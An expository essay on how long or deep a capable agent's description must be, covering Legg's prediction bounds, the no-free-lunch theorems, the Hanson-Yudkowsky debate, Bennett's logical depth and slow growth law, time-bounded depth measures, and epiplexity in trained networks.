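If computing time is limited, the predictor's length matters again. Legg observes that his construction still works for measures of complexity that include running time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. Consider all the sequences that programs of up to n bits can generate in at most T steps per symbol. A predictor that learns all of them must either be about n bits long or take more than about T steps to make some of its forecasts. If it were both shorter and faster, the sequence built to defeat it would belong to the set. A short predictor can learn the whole set by running all the candidate programs side by side, but this takes about 2ⁿ times as long, which is roughly a trillion times for n = 40.

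These two facts fix the ends of a length-compute curve for prediction. The curve is at least about n bits high at a budget of T steps and has dropped to a small number of bits by about 2ⁿT steps, but the two facts don't determine where in between it drops. Legg thought that a realistic theory would have to restrict both the predictor and the programs that generate the data, and account for how quickly the predictor learns. He expected the analysis to be much harder.

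### Predictors whose power nobody can prove

Legg's bound also limits what can be proved about predictors. Legg showed that for any consistent formal system that can express statements of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n", there is a threshold m such that the system cannot prove any true statement of this form when n is greater than m.

The proof adapts Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a program searches the proofs in a formal system until it finds one showing that some p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and then prints p. This program is short because it needs only a description of the formal system, which has a fixed length, and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. But any p it prints must have a complexity of about n, and a short program cannot print a complex one. For large n this is a contradiction, so the system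 contains no such proof. Legg puts the threshold on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, so the limit applies to programs that are still very short.

Legg could prove that a suitable predictor exists for every n because some value of the stored number h is correct, and a predictor containing that value works. Past the threshold, however, no proof can establish which value is correct, so nobody can prove that any particular predictor is suitable.

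Legg concluded that the development of very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. This follows if "very general" covers sequences that take an astronomically long time to compute, but not if it covers only those that computers can generate in a reasonable time, since Legg also proved that one short predictor learns all of these. It remains unproved whether any predictor can do this quickly, and his incompleteness theorem does not apply to that question.

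### No free lunch

The sequence that always contradicts a predictor is an extreme case of a more general fact. In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all methods of learning or search perform equally well on average when every possible problem is given equal weight. These results are known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

For prediction, this can be proved by counting. There are 1,048,576 sequences of 20 bits, and comparing a predictor's forecasts with any one of them gives a pattern of 20 hits and misses. Each pattern comes from exactly one sequence, because the pattern and the forecasts together determine each bit in turn. Every predictor therefore gets all 20 bits right on exactly one sequence and all 20 wrong on exactly one other. Averaged over all the sequences, it gets ten right, so the most elaborate learner does no better than a program that always forecasts 0.

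Any agent that does better than chance must therefore favour some worlds over others. The theorems do not show that this bias must be long, or that a capable agent needs a great deal of built-in knowledge. Solomonoff's bias, that short programs are more likely than long ones, takes one line to state. Equal weighting is also a strange standard, because almost all strings are incompressible. A string drawn at random from all of them is like a series of coin tosses, with nothing for an agent to learn. The theorems leave open how much an agent has to assume about the actual world to learn it from a realistic amount of data in a realistic time.

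### Built-in content in the human mind

Cosmides and Tooby, who hold the Swiss army knife view of the mind, think that people are born with a great many such assumptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* credits the knife comparison to the psychologist Steven Pinker. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, describe a brain made of many specialised circuits, each with a "crib sheet" for its own problem. Babies less than ten minutes old turn towards patterns that look like faces but not scrambled versions of them. At two and a half months they are surprised when one solid object seems to pass through another, which would not surprise a learner with no prior expectations. Bayes's rule, by contrast, applies equally to medical diagnosis and card games, so it contains nothing that would help with only one of them.

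Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, go further and argue that a mind with only general-purpose mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive. A general learner needs a measure of error, but what counts as an error differs between domains. For example, avoiding relatives is right when choosing a mate but wrong when someone needs help. Some relationships that matter for survival and reproduction also appear only as statistical patterns over many generations, so no individual could discover them in a lifetime. Lastly, a mind that treats every possibility alike faces a combinatorial explosion on problems of real-world complexity. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) still rejected the general-purpose mind two decades later.

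The point about errors shows that an agent's goals may take many bits to state. But a designer who supplies a reward signal has already stated them, and the learning method can stay short. The combinatorial explosion is a problem of time rather than description length. Built-in content reduces that time as a hint does in Sunehag's search for a secret string, where each extra bit halves the work.

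The patterns that span generations are the best argument for a long seed, because a learner cannot get them from its own experience. But they have to share a genome of at most 750 megabytes with the plan for the rest of the body, and some may be very short. For example, a tendency to look at face-like shapes can be encoded without describing anyone's face.

Cosmides and Tooby also say that natural selection favours designs that work, whether or not they are simple. If they are right, the many specialised parts of the human mind show how evolution happened to build a capable agent, and a different process might build a simpler one. Later evidence counts against their stronger claim that a general system could hardly solve even one of the problems our ancestors faced. Neural networks with no built-in knowledge of faces or grammar have learned to recognise people and hold conversations, although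 they need far more data than a child does. But the trained networks contain a great deal of learned information, so they are better evidence that a capable agent can grow from a short seed than that the grown agent can have a short description.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

The economist Robin Hanson applied a similar view to machines in a long debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed about whether a single AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson (2011) argued that this depended on whether powerful insights remain to be found about the architecture of thinking in general, as opposed to thinking about particular topics. He thought such insights were rare, and he expected future superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from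 "vast mental content and computational resources".

Hanson's main evidence comes from the history of innovation. He argues that most of the value of new technology comes from many small improvements, and that a broadly useful idea usually needs many supporting ideas before it works. He sees no reason for intelligence to be an exception, since it covers nearly every mental task. One of his examples is Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use each tool to build better ones, and he foresaw much of what the tools would look like. But his team never became radically productive, because effective tools also depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

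He also compares a mind to a city. New York is worth trillions of dollars more than the same area of empty land, but nobody expects a deep theory of cities that would let a planner design a vastly better one from scratch. A city works because people have got many details right, and the details depend on one another. If minds are like that, a capable mind has no short description, because the description would have to include each detail.

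Yudkowsky replies partly by comparing humans with chimpanzees. The human brain is about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and building it does not seem to take anywhere near a thousand times as many genes. Yet people can do things that chimpanzees cannot do at all, which suggests to him that a modest change in the brain's design had enormous effects. Hanson attributes the gap to culture. He argues that our ancestors crossed a threshold at which language let them accumulate what others had learned, and that this growing stock of content produced most of their later gains in ability.

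The clearest test case was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had previously built Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, and concluded from it that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible, but Yudkowsky thought almost everything in Cyc was fake knowledge. He proposed testing this by replacing every English name in a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before, while Cyc would be left with little more than some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that a person would fail the same test, because nobody can hold a conversation if random strings replace all the words.

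Cyc did not become a route to general intelligence. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of the two men's predictions, judges that Yudkowsky was "obviously right" about Cyc, since the most advanced AI systems don't need to import its knowledge. By 2011 Hanson allowed that Lenat might have collected too little content, or the wrong kind. Cyc's failure is evidence against writing content by hand, but it doesn't show that capable systems can do without content. Language models learned theirs from enormous quantities of text and would be of little use without it. The two positions on length are therefore compatible, because Yudkowsky was mostly talking about the algorithms that acquire and use knowledge, which belong to the seed, and Hanson about everything a capable mind has to end up knowing.

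### Whether better policies are longer

The content view implies that the policies that do well in a rich enough world will tend to be long. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, plotted reward against complexity for thousands of policies, though in very small worlds.

Each world was a ring of 21 cells, each holding a zero or a one. At every step, a fixed rule updated each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and Hernández-Orallo tried four. The agent occupied one cell and observed three bits from its immediate surroundings. It could stay or move one cell left or right, and it could keep, flip, clear or set the bit in its cell. Its reward, between 0 and 1, depended on how many ones surrounded it, with nearer cells counting for more.

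He generated 1,900 random policies in a language with six instructions, each between one and 20 instructions long, and ran each for 300 steps. To estimate complexity, he removed redundant instructions and compressed what was left, which gave a scale from 0 to 20. Another 100 agents acted at random for comparison. These are the results when every policy started from the same fresh world:

| Rule | Average reward | Best reward | Complexity of the simplest policy with the best reward | Correlation between complexity and reward |
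|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 110 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 122 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 164 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 11 | 0.09 |

Longer policies were hardly better on average. Hernández-Orallo suspects that even the slight correlations came from a quirk of the language, in which the instruction count reaches "set to one" before "set to zero". He also reports much higher correlations, from 0.70 to 0.94, between complexity and the best reward found at or below that complexity. These are weaker evidence than they seem, because the best reward so far cannot fall as longer policies are included.

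Extra length did sometimes allow a better policy. In another set of runs, each policy inherited the world as the previous one had left it, and Hernández-Orallo repeated these runs with 9,500 policies instead of 1,900. Under rule 110, the best reward rose from 0.74 to 0.81, and the complexity of the simplest policy that achieved it rose from 7 to 15. Under two of the other rules that complexity did not change, and under the fourth it rose from 3 to 5. Most long programs made poor use of their extra length. The sampling method did not favour those that used it well, whereas training and evolution both do.

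These worlds also contain very little to know. Hernández-Orallo proved that the simplest of the best policies for an episode of t steps satisfies

K(best policy) ≤ K(world) + K(t) + c

The proof uses another search over all candidates, this time testing them against a description of the world, which must include the reward and any other agents. For the cellular worlds, he estimates that this description would take at least a few thousand bits, which is far more than any of his policies used but tiny compared with a language model or a genome. An experiment in worlds like these could not have shown that a capable agent needs millions of bits. The same inequality applies to the content view in general, so if computation is unlimited, only a world with a long description can require a long policy.

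### A world bigger than the agent

Many reinforcement learning researchers think the world is too large for any agent to master. Under the big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton set out in 2024, the agent is much smaller than its world and cannot store the best fixed solution. It does better if it keeps learning and uses its limited capacity for whatever matters at the moment.

Earlier formal versions gave the agent an arbitrary limit on memory or computation. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, derive the limit from the fact that the agent is part of the world. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid in which each cell turns on or off according to the state of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer, so it can also simulate an agent as a finite patch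 of cells that exchanges signals with the cells around it. The patch is always smaller than the grid and has a finite number of internal states, so there are patterns of input and output that the agent cannot produce.

Lewandowski and colleagues then define a quantity called interactivity, which measures how much an agent's past helps to explain its future behaviour:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

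An agent has high interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but becomes simple to describe once its past is known. The greatest interactivity an agent can reach provably depends on its capacity, with both upper and lower bounds. Interactivity also has a version that computers can estimate, and an agent seeking to maximise this version provably does worse if it stops learning.

That last result depends largely on the definition. The computable version compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy, so an agent whose predictor stops learning automatically scores zero. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and the general ability to adapt a "thesis", to mark it as speculative. In their experiments, an agent observed only its own actions and tried to keep its interactivity high. Deep networks with purely linear units managed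 this, and did better as they grew, while standard nonlinear networks collapsed. This fits the claim that capacity limits interactivity, but it provides little evidence about agents with ordinary goals.

Capacity is also different from description length. An agent that keeps learning still has a single policy, and the seed program that produces it may be short. The grown agent's memory has to be large, but even that may have a short description if it was all computed from something simple, as Böck's Connect Four table was.

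The rule of the Game of Life, for example, fits in a sentence. If the starting pattern and the reward are simple too, then by Hernández-Orallo's inequality some best policy for an episode of any easily stated length also has a short description. But working out the policy from that description means simulating the world repeatedly, with every possible policy in it, and an agent that occupies a small patch of the grid cannot do that before it has to act. It needs to store conclusions that it, or whoever built it, worked out earlier, so the program it runs may have to be far longer than the shortest description of what it does.

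## The view that capable agents must be deep

On a third view, an agent's capability comes from the computational work stored in it, and the length of its description matters much less. A phone book has a long description but cannot do anything. A short program that tries every possible answer can solve almost any problem whose answers can be checked, but it takes far too long. A capable agent would be logically deep, meaning that it would hold the results of a long computation in a form it can use quickly.

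Bennett made this argument about useful objects in general. He held that a sequence that helps solve many problems is useful because it is deep, and that it may contain little information. Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz (1994), in *Computational Depth and Reducibility*, turned part of his argument into a theorem, which is the closest thing to a proof that capability requires depth. The theorem relies on Bennett's slow growth law.

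### The slow growth law

Bennett introduces the law with a flask of sterile nutrient solution. The second law of thermodynamics allows the solution to turn into a culture of bacteria, but this never happens unless a bacterium gets in. A single bacterium adds almost nothing to the flask's free energy, but in Bennett's account it brings nearly all the depth the culture will ever have, because the growth that follows mostly makes copies.

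The slow growth law generalises this example. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that uses chance can do so only with low probability.

The proof for deterministic processes is short. Suppose x is shallow, so that some fast program p prints x and p is compressible by at most s bits. Let f be a fast program that turns x into y. Running p and then f prints y quickly. The combined program cannot contain much redundancy, because anyone who had a compressed version of it could recover p, which is itself nearly incompressible. The combined program is therefore compressible by at most

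s + |f| + c bits

where c is a constant. If f is short, y has a fast program with little redundancy, so y is shallow too.

If f is long, the law gives no useful limit, because f might contain y. Everything that goes into the process counts, and the inputs have to be considered together. In one of Bennett's examples, a random string is combined bit by bit with a deep string. The random string and the result are each shallow, but together they immediately yield the deep string. Similarly, if someone encrypted a neural network's weights with a random key of the same length, the encrypted file would be shallow, and useless without the key.

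Applied to evolution, the law implies that if living things are deep, no fast process could have produced them from shallow beginnings without enormous luck. It does not imply that everything with a long history is deep. Bennett contrasts the earth with the sun, whose turbulence soon destroys evidence of details such as where its sunspots used to be. He also imagines a world in which deterministic pseudorandom choices replace every chance event in the earth's history. Organisms in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but would be about as deep as the real ones.

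Training a neural network starts with random weights, which are shallow, and a fairly short training program. The trained network's depth can therefore come only from the training data and the computation used in training. Jukic makes this point in a blog post and notes that internet text is already deep, so a language model inherits depth from the people who wrote the text. If an hour of extra training makes a model much better at a task that requires depth, most of the necessary work had probably already gone into the model or the new data.

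The law sets only a maximum, though, and time wasted during training adds no depth. A slower method than Böck's would produce the same Connect Four table, with the same depth.

### Useful sequences are deep

The theorem of Juedes and colleagues concerns infinite sequences of bits. A sequence is decidable if some program can compute any bit of it. A sequence is strongly deep if, for every computable time limit t, every constant c, and all but finitely many n, every program that prints the first n bits within t(n) steps can be compressed by at least c bits. So even under a very generous computable time limit, programs that print long initial stretches of the sequence contain redundancy.

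The definition of a useful sequence relies on the idea of a negligible set. A set of decidable sequences is negligible if a single computable strategy for betting on one bit after another, at even odds, wins unlimited amounts on every sequence in the set. For any time limit, the sequences that programs can decide within it form a negligible set, because a strategy with more time can run all those programs and bet on the ones that fit the data so far. The set of all decidable sequences is not negligible, because for any computable strategy, some program generates a sequence on which the strategy never gets ahead. Legg's lower bound on predictors relies on the same reasoning.

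A sequence x is weakly useful if programs that can look up bits of x can decide a non-negligible set of decidable sequences, all within one computable time limit. Without access to x, no computable time limit is enough to do this.

The standard example is the halting sequence, whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts when given the number n, and 0 if it runs forever. The first n bits contain only about log n bits of information, because we can reconstruct them from a count of how many of the first n programs halt. For the first million bits, that count takes about 20 bits to write. We run all million programs side by side until that many have halted, and then we know that the others never will.

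Yet the halting sequence speeds up every decidable problem. Suppose we want to know whether the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi is a 1. We can quickly write a program that computes this digit, then halts if it is 1 and loops forever if it is 0. The program's position in the list of programs is also the position of its bit in the halting sequence. By looking up that bit, we learn whether the program halts, and therefore whether the digit is 1, however long the program would have taken to run.

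The first n bits of a random sequence, such as a record of coin tosses, by contrast contain about n bits of information, exponentially more than the first n bits of the halting sequence. But in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), they help to decide only the problems in a class called BPP, which randomised algorithms can already solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. One example is checking whether two algebraic formulas are equal by substituting random numbers into both. Anyone with a coin can generate the random bits these algorithms need, so possessing a particular random sequence is no advantage.

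Juedes and colleagues proved that every weakly useful sequence is strongly deep. Given any time limit, almost every decidable sequence is nearly incompressible, meaning that the shortest program that prints its first n bits within the limit is almost n bits long. But because the sequence is decidable, a fixed program can print the same bits from the number n alone if it has enough time. For a million bits, the shortest program could be almost a million bits long with the time limit and about 20 bits plus a constant without it. Every fast program for the sequence is therefore full of redundancy, which makes the sequence deep relative to that time limit.

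Suppose x is weakly useful. The sequences it helps to decide do not form a negligible set, so at least one of them is deep in this way. A program can compute that sequence quickly from x, so by the slow growth law x must be deep as well. The argument works for every time limit, so x is strongly deep.

The theorem shows that usefulness requires depth, but depth does not guarantee usefulness. Lathrop and Lutz showed in *Recursive Computational Depth* that some strongly deep sequences are not even weakly useful. They compare such a sequence to a great work of literature, some of whose value remains hidden however many times people read it. The essay *Measuring Complexity* makes a similar objection, arguing that depth measures how hard an object would be to replace rather than its value. The last California condor would be far harder to replace than the billionth cow, but the cow is more useful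 to someone who wants a meal or a jacket. A deep agent could likewise be useless, since a long computation can produce a great deal that doesn't help with any task.

### Rules that take too long to apply

The physicist Giorgio Parisi linked depth to intelligence more directly in an essay with the same title as Yudkowsky's, *Complexity and Intelligence*. He considers machines that learn a rule from examples by adjusting M switches. A machine's propensity for a rule is the fraction of all 2ᴹ settings under which it follows the rule without error. If very few settings produce a rule, the machine is unlikely to learn it, so the machine's design largely determines what it can learn.

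Parisi then uses a universal computer with unlimited time as his ideal, with the bits of its program as its switches. Its propensity for a rule is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the rule's Kolmogorov complexity, which is similar to the rule's weight in Solomonoff induction. He measures the intelligence of any other machine by how closely its propensities match those of the ideal. A machine that always answers quickly scores badly, because it probably cannot carry out many rules that have short descriptions but take a long time to compute. Intelligence by this definition includes the ability to learn such rules, which have low complexity and high logical depth.

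His example is quantum mechanics, which gives a short description of chemistry, but computing a molecule's properties from it can take enormous effort. Chemists often use valence theory and a table of electronegativities instead, which take longer to write down but are much quicker to apply.

Parisi raises the main objection to his own definition. It might suit a disembodied being with unlimited time, but a very deep rule is useless to a creature that has just met a lion. He writes that evolution prefers "a living donkey to a dead doctor", so it probably did not select us for learning very deep rules. He adds that the shortest rules may be fragile. The shortest program for pronouncing Italian might have a completely different structure from the shortest one for Spanish, so a learner that needs both may do better with a longer program that is easy to extend. He expects practical machines to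 use rules that are a compromise, with "low, but not too low complexity" and high, but not too high, depth.

His objection applies to work an agent does at the moment of decision and has less force against work done in advance. The chemist with a table of electronegativities can answer quickly because other people have already made the measurements and calculations. Parisi's definition therefore supports depth in the use of a rule, while the theorem about useful sequences supports depth in what an agent has stored.

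### No buildable agent is strongly deep

The theorem does not apply directly to any agent that people could build. Such an agent runs a program, so its policy, written out as an endless list of actions, is a computable sequence. No computable sequence is strongly deep. Given n, the program that computes the sequence can print its first n bits within a computable time. For infinitely many n, the number n is incompressible, so the program and n together form a fast description with almost no redundancy.

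Bienvenu and Porter (2024) proved in *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* that a program with an endless supply of coin tosses has probability zero of producing a strongly deep sequence, even if it runs forever. They also showed that this does not hold for sequences that are deep only relative to one fixed time limit. Any result that applies to real agents must therefore concern depth relative to a time limit.

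Sophistication fails for a similar reason. Antunes and colleagues equated it with depth, measured on a particular scale. On that scale, ignoring logarithmic terms, a thousand bits of sophistication would mean a computation that runs longer than any halting program shorter than about a thousand bits. A program that short can calculate a tower of a thousand exponents, 2^(2^(2^…)), and count up to it before halting.

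No computable function of a string's length bounds such running times. Antunes and colleagues note that strings with nearly maximal sophistication encode the solution to the halting problem for shorter programs. By the slow growth law, a feasible process that starts from shallow materials will almost certainly never produce such a string. So the policies of a thermostat and a chess champion both have sophistication close to zero, and we cannot use the measure to determine which is more capable.

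### Depth relative to a time limit

A version of depth that suits finite objects comes from Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*. They subtract an object's Kolmogorov complexity from the length of the shortest program that prints it within a time limit t:

depth_t(x) = K_t(x) − K(x)

The result is the number of bits that unlimited time would save. On a length-compute curve for the single object x, it is how far the curve falls beyond the budget t.

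Finite objects can be very deep by this measure. At least 2⁵⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits look almost random to any program limited to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, even though each has a description of about 500 bits plus a logarithmic term. The proof uses an alphabetical list of all the 1,000-bit strings that no program of 998 bits or fewer prints within the limit. More than half of all 1,000-bit strings are on this list, and each of the first 2⁵⁰⁰ can be described by its position, which takes 500 bits. But compiling the list takes more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, so the proof doesn't show that any real agent is this deep.

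*Computational Depth* also connects depth with usefulness. If a program can solve a computable problem in polynomial time by looking things up in a shallow table, then small circuits can solve it without the table. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates for inputs of one length, and it is small if the number of gates grows only polynomially with that length. If a shallow table gave this kind of help with even one NP-complete problem, the hardest kind of problem whose answers are quick to check, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of apparently harder problem classes, would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists think this is very unlikely.

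However, this measure is too coarse to be of much use for trained networks. It ignores any difference that can be made up by writing out a small circuit. Any computable policy that small circuits can carry out therefore counts as shallow, even if finding those circuits took centuries. A neural network is essentially such a circuit, so the measure leaves out the work of training it.

Doty and Moser, in *Feasible Depth*, proved something closer to the original theorem for problems that take at most exponential time. They define depth by how well programs with limited time can predict the answers to an endless series of yes-or-no questions. A predictor gives a probability for each answer without seeing the earlier ones, and its score is the money a gambler would have after betting according to those probabilities. A problem is deep if, for every predictor, another that typically takes more time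 gets a higher score at infinitely many points in the series. At those points, the second score must exceed the first by a factor that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of questions so far.

Their class E contains the problems that some program can decide in at most 2^(cn) steps on n-bit inputs, where the constant c may differ between problems. They proved that any problem is deep if looking up its answers helps to decide a non-negligible part of E within fixed limits. The looked-up questions must also be in the same order as the original ones and not much longer, which excludes some ways a stored answer could help.

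One such problem is to decide whether a given program accepts a given input within its time limit, which is a version of the halting problem. Unlike the full halting sequence, this is decidable, so computable objects can be both useful and deep in Doty and Moser's sense. Solving it takes at most about 2^(n²) steps for an n-bit input, but that limit is already 2⁴⁰⁰ for 20 bits. Doty and Moser also proved that no problem inside E is useful for E in this way. A table of answers can speed up that much of the class only if computing the table takes longer than computing anything in the class. This is the same relationship as in the original theorem, with exponential time in place of all computable time.

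The slow growth law is less certain when time limits are polynomial. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006) showed in *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* that, with depth defined as K_t − K, the law holds if good pseudorandom generators exist. These are fast programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that circuits of limited size cannot distinguish from coin tosses. The law would fail if randomised algorithms could solve every exponential-time problem in polynomial time. Such an algorithm could turn shallow coin tosses into a deep string, namely the first string that has no short, fast program. Hardly anyone expects randomised algorithms to be so powerful, but nobody had ruled it out when the paper appeared.

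### When a task requires a deep agent

An agent does not need to be deep to solve problems whose solutions are shallow. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* proves this for logical formulas, where the task is to find values of the variables that make the formula true. If some solution has depth d once the formula is known, an algorithm can find a solution by picking short programs at random, running each for a limited time and checking whether it prints one.

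The method works because shallow solutions cannot be rare. If only a few solutions had short, fast programs, we could describe each one even more briefly by its position in a list of those solutions, which would make them deep. Each random program therefore succeeds with probability at least about 2^(−d), up to polynomial factors. This bound is about one in a thousand when d is 10 bits, but it falls to about one in 10¹⁸ when d is 60 bits, and the algorithm may then take too long.

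Tasks with deep answers are different. Suppose an agent takes an hour to answer a long list of questions, and that even with the questions supplied, every program that could produce the answers within a century contains a great deal of redundancy. Running the agent quickly turns its stored program and the questions into the answers. By the slow growth law, the stored program must already be deep relative to the questions.

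This argument applies the reasoning behind the theorem of Juedes and colleagues to finite objects, so it covers agents that people can build. It supports the view that capable agents are deep, but only for fast agents whose tasks have deep answers. A slow agent can be shallow because it computes its answers after it receives the questions. An agent that mostly recalls arbitrary facts, such as the names of rivers, can also be shallow because its answers need many bits but little computation.

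It is hard to show that any practical task has deep answers, because people may have overlooked a short, fast method. Bennett notes that proving an object deep can take exponential effort, and that no proof can establish that an object is shallow. In 2012 he added that nobody could exhibit a system that provably generates depth more than polynomial in the memory it uses, because it is not known whether every problem solvable with polynomial memory can also be solved in polynomial time. The case for deep real-world tasks therefore rests on the fact that people have long failed to find shortcuts, and on conjectures such as the existence of good pseudorandom generators.

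### The lookup-table objection

Böck's Connect Four table seems to be a counterexample to the whole view. A player with the table can play perfectly by looking up a few entries before each move. This player would refute the view if "deep" meant doing a great deal of computation before every action.

The two days of computation happened before the player with the table started. Another player might instead run a short solving program before every move. If both break ties in the same way, they have the same policy, with the same depth, but they store different things. The second player stores the short program, which is shallow, and has to wait for it to finish. The first stores the program's results, which are deep if no short program could have produced them much faster.

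The halting problem gives an extreme version of this contrast. Chaitin's halting probability, Ω, contains the same information as the halting sequence in a much shorter form. Bédard explains how to extract that information. To find out which programs of up to j bits halt, we run all programs side by side and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p halts. Once the first j bits of the total match the first j bits of Ω, no program of up to j bits that is still running can ever halt, because it would push the total too high.

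So j bits of Ω can replace a table of about 2ʲ⁺¹ entries, but extracting the answers from Ω takes longer than any computable function of j, while the table gives each answer in one step. Bennett calls an object "wise" if it is deep and makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects shallow relative to it, meaning that they can be derived from it quickly. The halting table is wise, but Ω is shallow because it is incompressible, and the computation that turns it into answers still has to be done.

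Luck could also produce a table without a long computation, but each bit of significance halves the chance of that, so luck is not a serious explanation for a table with thousands of such bits. The objection therefore does not affect the slow growth law or the results about useful sequences and problems, since these all concern the work that went into making an object.

It does refute the claim that capable agents must think for a long time before they act. Parisi's definition comes nearest to requiring this, since it gives machines credit for carrying out slow rules, but his own example of the lion counts against such a requirement. Complete tables would be impossibly large for most tasks, so real agents usually have to combine stored results with some computation when they act. How much they can store depends partly on how well a network can learn the results of a search. The slow growth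 law limits how quickly depth can appear, but it does not determine whether the work happens while an agent is being built or while it is deciding what to do.

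## How far capable agents can be compressed or distilled

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The rules and the training method both have short descriptions, so the finished network has low Kolmogorov complexity and low sophistication. Yet the network has tens of millions of parameters, and without them the program would have to train again from the rules. To quantify how much such an agent has stored, we need a measure for observers who lack the compute to repeat the training.

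### Structure for an observer with limited time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues, proposes such a measure. Imagine a sender who wants to transmit a dataset in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a program P that gives a probability to every dataset that might have occurred. The actual dataset X follows, in a code based on those probabilities, which takes log₂(1/P(X)) bits. The program must finish within T steps. Let P* be the program that makes the average total as small as possible:

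|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here E is the average over the datasets that the source could produce. The total then splits into two quantities:

S_T(X) = |P*|  and  H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with budget T can use. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, which covers everything that looks random to that observer. For coin tosses, the best program gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is close to zero and all the bits count as entropy.

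Adding a time limit to sophistication would be simpler than using epiplexity, but it would give every string the same tiny sophistication. In one version of sophistication, the model is a program that must halt on every input, and the rest of the description is the input that makes it print the string x. A universal computer cannot be the model, because it runs forever on some inputs. With a time limit, a universal computer with a timer can be the model, because it always halts. It takes a fixed number of bits to describe, and its input can be the shortest fast program for x. Epiplexity avoids this problem because P has to calculate probabilities within the time limit. A universal computer with a timer could produce samples by running random programs, but to calculate the probability of one string it would have to run every program that might print it.

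Pseudorandom generators show how much the time limit matters. Suppose a generator stretches a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few hundred bits plus the length of the generator. But Finzi and colleagues proved that, for any observer without the seed and limited to polynomial time, a good generator's output has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. The generator, though deterministic, has turned 256 bits of apparent randomness into about a million. The rule that running a program adds almost no complexity still holds, because it assumes unlimited time.

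Proving that a source contains a lot of structure is harder. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Finzi and colleagues could show only that for some sources of n-bit strings, epiplexity grows at least as fast as log n, which is about 20 when n is a million. The claim that real data contain far more structure than this rests on measurement.

### Measuring structure with neural networks

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks and estimate how many bits it takes to transmit a trained one. Their more rigorous method transmits the training run, because sending the weights directly would waste bits, especially for a large network trained on little data. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained student network, and the sender also has a teacher network. At each step the teacher generates some data, the sender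 transmits it, and both copies of the student train on it. The number of bits sent at each step is roughly the divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, so a step takes very few bits once the student predicts the teacher well. The total number of bits over all steps is the length of the student's description.

A cruder method measures the area between the training-loss curve and its final value. Its estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in the same order.

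The clearest experiments use cellular automata like those in Hernández-Orallo's study, where a fixed rule updates a row of zeros and ones. The networks had to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting state. Under rule 15 the pattern is periodic, and the networks soon predicted it perfectly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so entropy was maximal and epiplexity negligible. Under rule 54 they kept improving as they trained for longer, so entropy was medium and epiplexity high. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to apply, so the same amount of computation can create structure for a limited observer, only noise, or very little of either.

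Another experiment with rule 54 shows the trade-off between length and computation. Some networks had to predict the state after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote out every fourth state. With little computation, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as computation increased. Finzi and colleagues think the direct networks were learning about the moving patterns that rule 54 produces and what happens when those patterns collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the networks that wrote out intermediate states suddenly gave the shorter total description, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned the short rule itself and were applying it repeatedly.

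A predictor can also need more structure than the process that generated its data. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five of the starting bits from the network. To predict as well as possible, the network had to work out which starting states were still consistent with the part of the answer it had already seen. The computation this required grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, and the epiplexity grew too, although the generating process stayed just as simple. Similarly, a detective novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader has to solve the case to predict the name.

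With unlimited time, a few lines of code that search every possible continuation would play perfect chess. An agent that has to move within seconds, such as AlphaZero, needs a great deal of structure, which training creates in its parameters.

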